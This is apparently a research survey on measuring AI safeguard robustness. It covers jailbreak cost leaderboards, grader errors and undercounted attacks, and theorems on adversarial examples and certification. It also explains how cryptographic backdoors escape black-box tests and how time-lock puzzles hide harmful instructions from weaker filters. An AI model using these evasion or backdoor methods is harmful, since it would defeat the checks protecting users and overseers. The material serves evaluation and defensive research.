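Testers can also measure a safeguard by the time or money an attacker needs to get past it for the first time. This measure doesn't require a definition of a typical attempt, and it remains useful even if every safeguard eventually fails, which is likely. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the time to a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. The institute broke every system it tested, so a success rate per system would have stayed at 100% and not shown the improvement.

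In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, published a leaderboard based on cost. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer, on requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tried each combination on eight requests per field. If at least half worked, they tried it on 24 more, and if at least half of those worked, on the full set of 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one field.

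| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too wide to be due to chance. Expertise raised the share of combinations that worked from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini, although the red-teamer had not tailored them to either model.

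The dollar figures are less solid than the ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, which is the total spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues also calculated the expected cost for an attacker who screens combinations one at a time on eight requests, confirms each promising one on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. That attacker would pay $206 for the same model and field, or $954 without the quick screening. With screening, Gemini costs between $307 and $581 in the four fields where it broke, so "under $300" is true under only one definition of cost.

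The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound on an attacker's average cost. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, then at most 0.3% of all combinations would work, with 95% confidence. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 334 combinations on average, which would cost $14,200. The bound is the same for every model and field in which the search found nothing, so it can't rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attackers could also spend much less than the average. If the true share were 0.3%, one in ten would succeed within the first 35 combinations, at about a tenth of the cost. That share of the toolkit's 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the toolkit could still contain many universal jailbreaks for the two models that withstood the search.

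Grading errors may have hidden some successes. When people checked 600 responses, the automatic grader had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If the misses are spread evenly, a combination that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, and would usually fall short of the 75% threshold. This could partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It probably doesn't explain the zeros for Claude and GPT in the other fields, because the human checkers found no real jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen responses from earlier versions of those two models.

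A more serious limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the model's responses. They explain that such attacks cost too much to run at this scale, but can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Adaptive attacks also broke most of the 12 language-model defenses re-tested in 2025. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about the two models that scored highest. FAR.AI acknowledges this, calling the result a floor that does not guarantee that a model that passes is secure.

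FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any field with its toolkit for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. But the UK AI Security Institute found one for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). At $500 an hour, that would come to $3,000, well below $14,200. The two teams may have tested different safeguards, since OpenAI says it fixed the problem and its outside testers confirmed the fix. The institute wasn't able to verify the final configuration.

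### Newer results and changing safeguards

The evaluations published since the summer mostly use fixed prompts or are still collecting attacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, November 2026) reports results on 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, gave a forbidden answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Each of those two therefore gave at most 18 forbidden answers, which puts an upper bound of 1.4% on its rate for similar requests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the new contest offers $300,000 for ways to jailbreak AI agents.

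Any of these results can go out of date within weeks. Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards at least twice in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on July 1 that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 7 that Anthropic had since cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI's July result for biology therefore describes a system that Anthropic no longer runs, though the new settings may be no easier to break, since most of the blocked requests were presumably harmless.

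People also disagree about what counts as a break. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after the model's release. Cyber requests are particularly hard to judge because security professionals write exploits and break into systems as part of authorized tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A grader who sees only the conversation can't know either, so two honest testers could count different numbers of successes in the same logs.

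### Attackers outside the tests

Everyone in these programs knew the rules and expected a reward or a publication. There is much less evidence about people who attack classifiers for their own ends. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, 2022), one of the few direct studies, examined phishing pages that a commercial detector had trouble with in real use. The pages relied on simple, low-effort changes to their appearance, and the researchers saw no sign of the gradient methods common in the academic literature.

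This is good evidence about how phishers behave, and a defender with a limited budget should probably deal with the simple tricks first. But it is weak evidence about the maximum success rate, because attackers use easy methods as long as they work, so we can't tell from their current habits what they could do against a better detector.

Logs from a deployed classifier also undercount successes, because an attack that gets through unnoticed looks like ordinary traffic. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a company's service and 200 succeed. The company records all 800 failures, because its classifier blocked them, but later discovers only 20 of the successes. Its records then show 20 successes in 820 known attempts, or 2.4%, when the true rate is 20%. To correct the figure, the company would need to know what share of successes it discovers, and it can't work that out from the same records.

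Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers, a terrorist group and state hackers used language models. Such incident reports show that misuse happens, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many others tried and gave up, or how many succeeded undetected. Some successes stay hidden even though the people who found them would like to report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who find a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the company.

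An attacker whom Claude or GPT refuses can also take the same request to a weaker model, as FAR.AI warns in its announcement. The first company would record a blocked attempt, and the second might not notice anything.

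## Theorems on what robustness and certification can reach

At a budget of 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 classifier has 73.71% robust accuracy, and the highest certified accuracy is 40.39%. Better training and better proofs may raise both figures, but several theorems set limits that no classifier, certificate or test can exceed. Each theorem rests on an assumption, which usually determines how much the theorem implies for a real system.

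### Small errors on a large sphere

Imagine a classifier for points on a globe that is wrong on 1% of the surface. If the errors fill a round cap at the north pole, the average point is 79° from the nearest error. Spheres with more dimensions behave differently. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so any single coordinate is usually only about 1/√n, and nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the surface then has to reach almost to the equator, which brings it close to nearly every point:

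| Dimensions | Average distance to the nearest error, 1% wrong | One in 10 million wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79° | 90° |
| 500 | 6° | 13° |
| 150,528 | 0.3° | 0.8° |

These are the best cases. By an old result in geometry, the isoperimetric inequality, a cap is the error region that stays farthest from the other points on average. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this to prove that on a sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

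Φ⁻¹(accuracy) ÷ √n

whatever the classifier. The effect behind the bound is called concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define it through the largest share of a space that can lie more than ε away from a set containing at least half of it. On high-dimensional spheres, that share shrinks exponentially as ε grows.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random points, 10 million from each sphere. PGD found misclassified points on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The distances PGD found cluster tightly around their average, so an attacker with a budget of 0.18 would succeed on about half of the points. The random test shows, at 95%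 confidence, that the failure rate on the inner sphere is below 3 in 10 million. If a network failed at exactly that rate, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error could not exceed about 0.22.

The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors. A simpler network with squared hidden units learned a perfect boundary from 50 million training points and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on one million points, it still had adversarial examples, even though its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰.

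### Why images may escape

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to uneven data. For images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1, take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. The share of that class that is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 budget of ε is at least

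1 − U · exp(−2πε²) ÷ (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, compared with an even spread. If U is 1, at least 99.97% of the images are vulnerable at a budget of 1.

How much the theorem guarantees depends on U. Suppose a class of CIFAR-sized images is spread evenly over a region that covers half the range of each of the 3,072 values. Then U is 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees nothing until the budget reaches about 18.4, which is enough to change every value by 85 of the 255 steps. Real classes are probably far more concentrated, because neighboring pixels tend to be alike. The theorem is weaker still for L∞ changes, because the formula is the same but a budget above 1 has no meaning.

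Shafahi and colleagues also show that having more pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. Doubling the width this way doubles the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier, so the change per pixel stays the same. Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool at higher resolutions, which must be due to their training. CIFAR-10 photographs were far more vulnerable than enlarged digits of nearly the same dimension, which the researchers attribute to the photographs being more complex.

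Gilmer and colleagues found that classifiers of handwritten digits could be much more robust. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits but was an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere theorem as "a warning about geometry" rather than proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

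One version of the argument does hold for real photographs, because the spread comes from added noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian distributions, in which half-spaces replace spherical caps. If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, at least half of the copies are within 2.33σ of an error. For an ImageNet photograph and σ = 0.1, the noise typically moves the image by 39, but at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. This limits robustness on noisy images, though the clean photograph may be farther from an error.

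Newer theorems make assumptions about the network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but the proof doesn't cover trained networks. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke showed in 2021 that fitting noisy data smoothly takes roughly one parameter for every number in the training set, or about 150 million for CIFAR-10. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers also need more parameters than the data alone would require, and points out that the 2021 proof depends on concentration of measure. If real data meet that condition, only large networks could be robust.

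### Accuracy against robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case in which no training method could avoid this. Each input has one reliable feature, which matches the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many weak features that each correlate very slightly with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. But if an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, the mean changes from 0.03 to −0.03, and the same rule is right only 0.13% of the time.

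The theorem covers every classifier. If the reliable feature is right with probability p and the clean error rate is at most δ, robust accuracy is at most

δ · p ÷ (1 − p)

With p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The proof uses the fact that an attacked +1 input whose reliable feature is right looks exactly like a clean −1 input whose reliable feature is wrong, and the same holds with the labels swapped. A classifier therefore gets such an attacked input right only if it gets the matching clean input wrong. Inputs whose reliable feature is wrong make up 5% of all clean inputs, so a classifier that is wrong on only 1% of clean inputs can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It is then right on at most a fifth of the 95% of attacked inputs whose reliable feature is right, which gives 19%. Errors on other clean inputs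 would add less to its robust accuracy.

The attacker's budget must be large enough to make one class look like the other. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the changed inputs are then not proper adversarial examples. In the numerical example, a typical attacked input is about three million times as likely to come from the other class as from its original one, even if its reliable feature still matches the original label. The classifier's new answer counts as a mistake only because the threat model keeps that label.

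Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes of real images come this close together. They measured the smallest L∞ distance between images of different classes, setting aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images:

| Images | Between training images | Between test and training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
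| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class of the nearest possible image has perfect clean and robust accuracy for budgets up to r. An attacker who moves an image by up to r leaves it at most r from its own class and at least r from any other. For CIFAR-10, a separation of 0.212 gives r = 27/255, more than three times the usual budget.

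The measurements cover only the images in the collections, so they support this theorem less than they seem to. If 60,000 CIFAR-sized images had random pixel values and random labels, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 at some pixel. The classes would be very well separated by this measure, but there would be nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, and that the remaining difficulty is how to train such a classifier.

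*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any training set size, there is a family of data distributions on which every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy. Yet each distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple method learns a classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is easy to learn because the sign of one input number gives the label in every distribution. But a classifier that relies on this number can't be robust, and the training data don't contain enough information to find one that is.

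The best CIFAR-10 model has only about one percentage point less clean accuracy than a network with ordinary training, so a trade-off between accuracy and robustness explains little of its 26.3% error rate under attack. These theorems don't rule out a much lower error rate at 8/255, but they don't show how much data would be needed to achieve it.

### The dimension barrier for noise-based certificates

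Randomized smoothing certifies an L2 radius that doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels. To get an L∞ certificate, a tester has to divide that radius by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, because changing every value by ε gives an L2 change of ε√d. The table shows the effect for noise with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
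| √d | 55 | 388 |
| Certified L2 radius | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Certified L∞ radius, Gaussian noise | 8.8/255 | 1.3/255 |
| Certified L∞ radius, uniform noise | 0.1/255 | 0.002/255 |

The last row uses an exact formula from *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019). Uniform noise does worse because its certified radius shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d. Certifying an ImageNet photograph at the usual 4/255 with Gaussian noise would take σ = 1.6, even with a unanimous vote. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would obscure the picture.

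Changing the noise helps little. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently for each value. Take a network whose output depends only on the sum of all the values. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, while an attacker who shifts every value by ε moves the sum by dε, so a shift of around σ/√d per value is enough to change the vote. With two classes and 90% of the votes for the winning class, no such noise can certify an L∞ radius above 2.24σ/√d, and Gaussian noise already certifies 1.28σ/√d.

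Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the condition that the noise be independent. If an attacker's shift changed the noise recognizably, some network could detect this and change its vote. The noise must therefore be wide enough to hide a shift towards any corner of the permitted box. At least d/2 of these directions are at right angles to each other, and adding up the noise needed in each shows that the variance per pixel must grow in proportion to d. But the constants are loose. For ImageNet at 4/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the proof gives a lower bound of 0.3 on the average standard deviation, while Gaussian noise would need 9.

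Larger images might compensate by tolerating more noise, since a network can average neighboring pixels. Kumar and colleagues saw this with CIFAR-10 photographs, whose certified L∞ radius at low noise grew with resolution. But from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, a harder task, the L2 radius hardly grew, and the L∞ radius shrank by nearly the full factor of seven.

The barrier applies to certificates that use only the votes and must hold for every possible network. It does not apply to a verifier that examines the weights, or to a network built to limit L∞ changes.

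### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company has chosen. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

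For example, a 512-bit signature fits into the lowest bits of 512 of the values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, changing each value by at most 1/255. The key holder can then make the classifier fail on every photograph. If only one pattern of bits is valid for each message, a random pattern works with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. A tester who makes 299 attempts without a success can correctly report an upper bound of 1% for her own procedure, although the key holder's success rate is 100%. Better attacks don't help her, because finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature.

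Suppose that some training method produces a classifier with no adversarial examples. Adding the signature check gives every input an adversarial example. No efficient test that only submits inputs and reads the answers can distinguish the two classifiers, so a test that passes the robust one will almost always pass the other too. If secure signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, black-box testing therefore can't provide a general guarantee of robustness. The original classifier is still robust, and a classifier from an honest developer has no secret key for anyone to use. The theorem shows only that the test can't establish that a classifier is robust.

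Someone who can read the network's code may notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They also constructed backdoors that remain undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights and training data, but only for certain networks with one hidden layer. In one of these, the company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer's weights. Adding a secret pattern to any input then reverses the network's answer. Finding the backdoor would be as hard as solving lattice problems on which some modern encryption relies. This does not contradict the proofs that verifiers produce. Verification is NP-complete, so a sound verifier would probably run out of time on a large backdoored network of this type.

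A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Smoothing certificates hold for any network, including a malicious one, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for averaging a network's answers over nearby inputs. Their guarantee covers only changes smaller than the averaging radius, so a company that knows the radius can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. In 2025 Goldwasser and three co-authors published further methods for removing backdoors without detecting them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes these constructions from the more familiar kind, which attackers plant by tampering with training data. Goldwasser and colleagues had already suggested that such tampering would probably leave statistical traces.

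### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a related result for filters that screen requests to a language model. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and, once in use, has no access to the model's internals. Under these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones.

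The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a number N. With N = 77, the first results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out that a million squarings give the same result as four, which is 9. If N were hundreds of digits long and the cycle too long to notice, anyone who didn't know the factors would have to do the squarings one by one. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of a harmless-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follows the instruction, but the filter doesn't have time, so it can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

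Two other versions cover filters with more computing power, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or have a public key built in. Another theorem covers filters applied to the model's answers, including filters more powerful than the model. It applies to answers whose harmfulness nobody can efficiently judge, such as a business plan with subtle discriminatory effects.

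Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, since it searches prompts for puzzles and obeys what it finds. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed only theoretical. A milder form of the problem would be a request in a cipher that a large model can decode and a small filter can't.

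Their conclusion that no external filter can make a model safe goes further than the theorem, which establishes only that for some models, every fast filter fails. A filter may still work well for a particular model. The main theorem also doesn't cover Anthropic's newest classifiers, because they use the model's activations and answers as well as the request.
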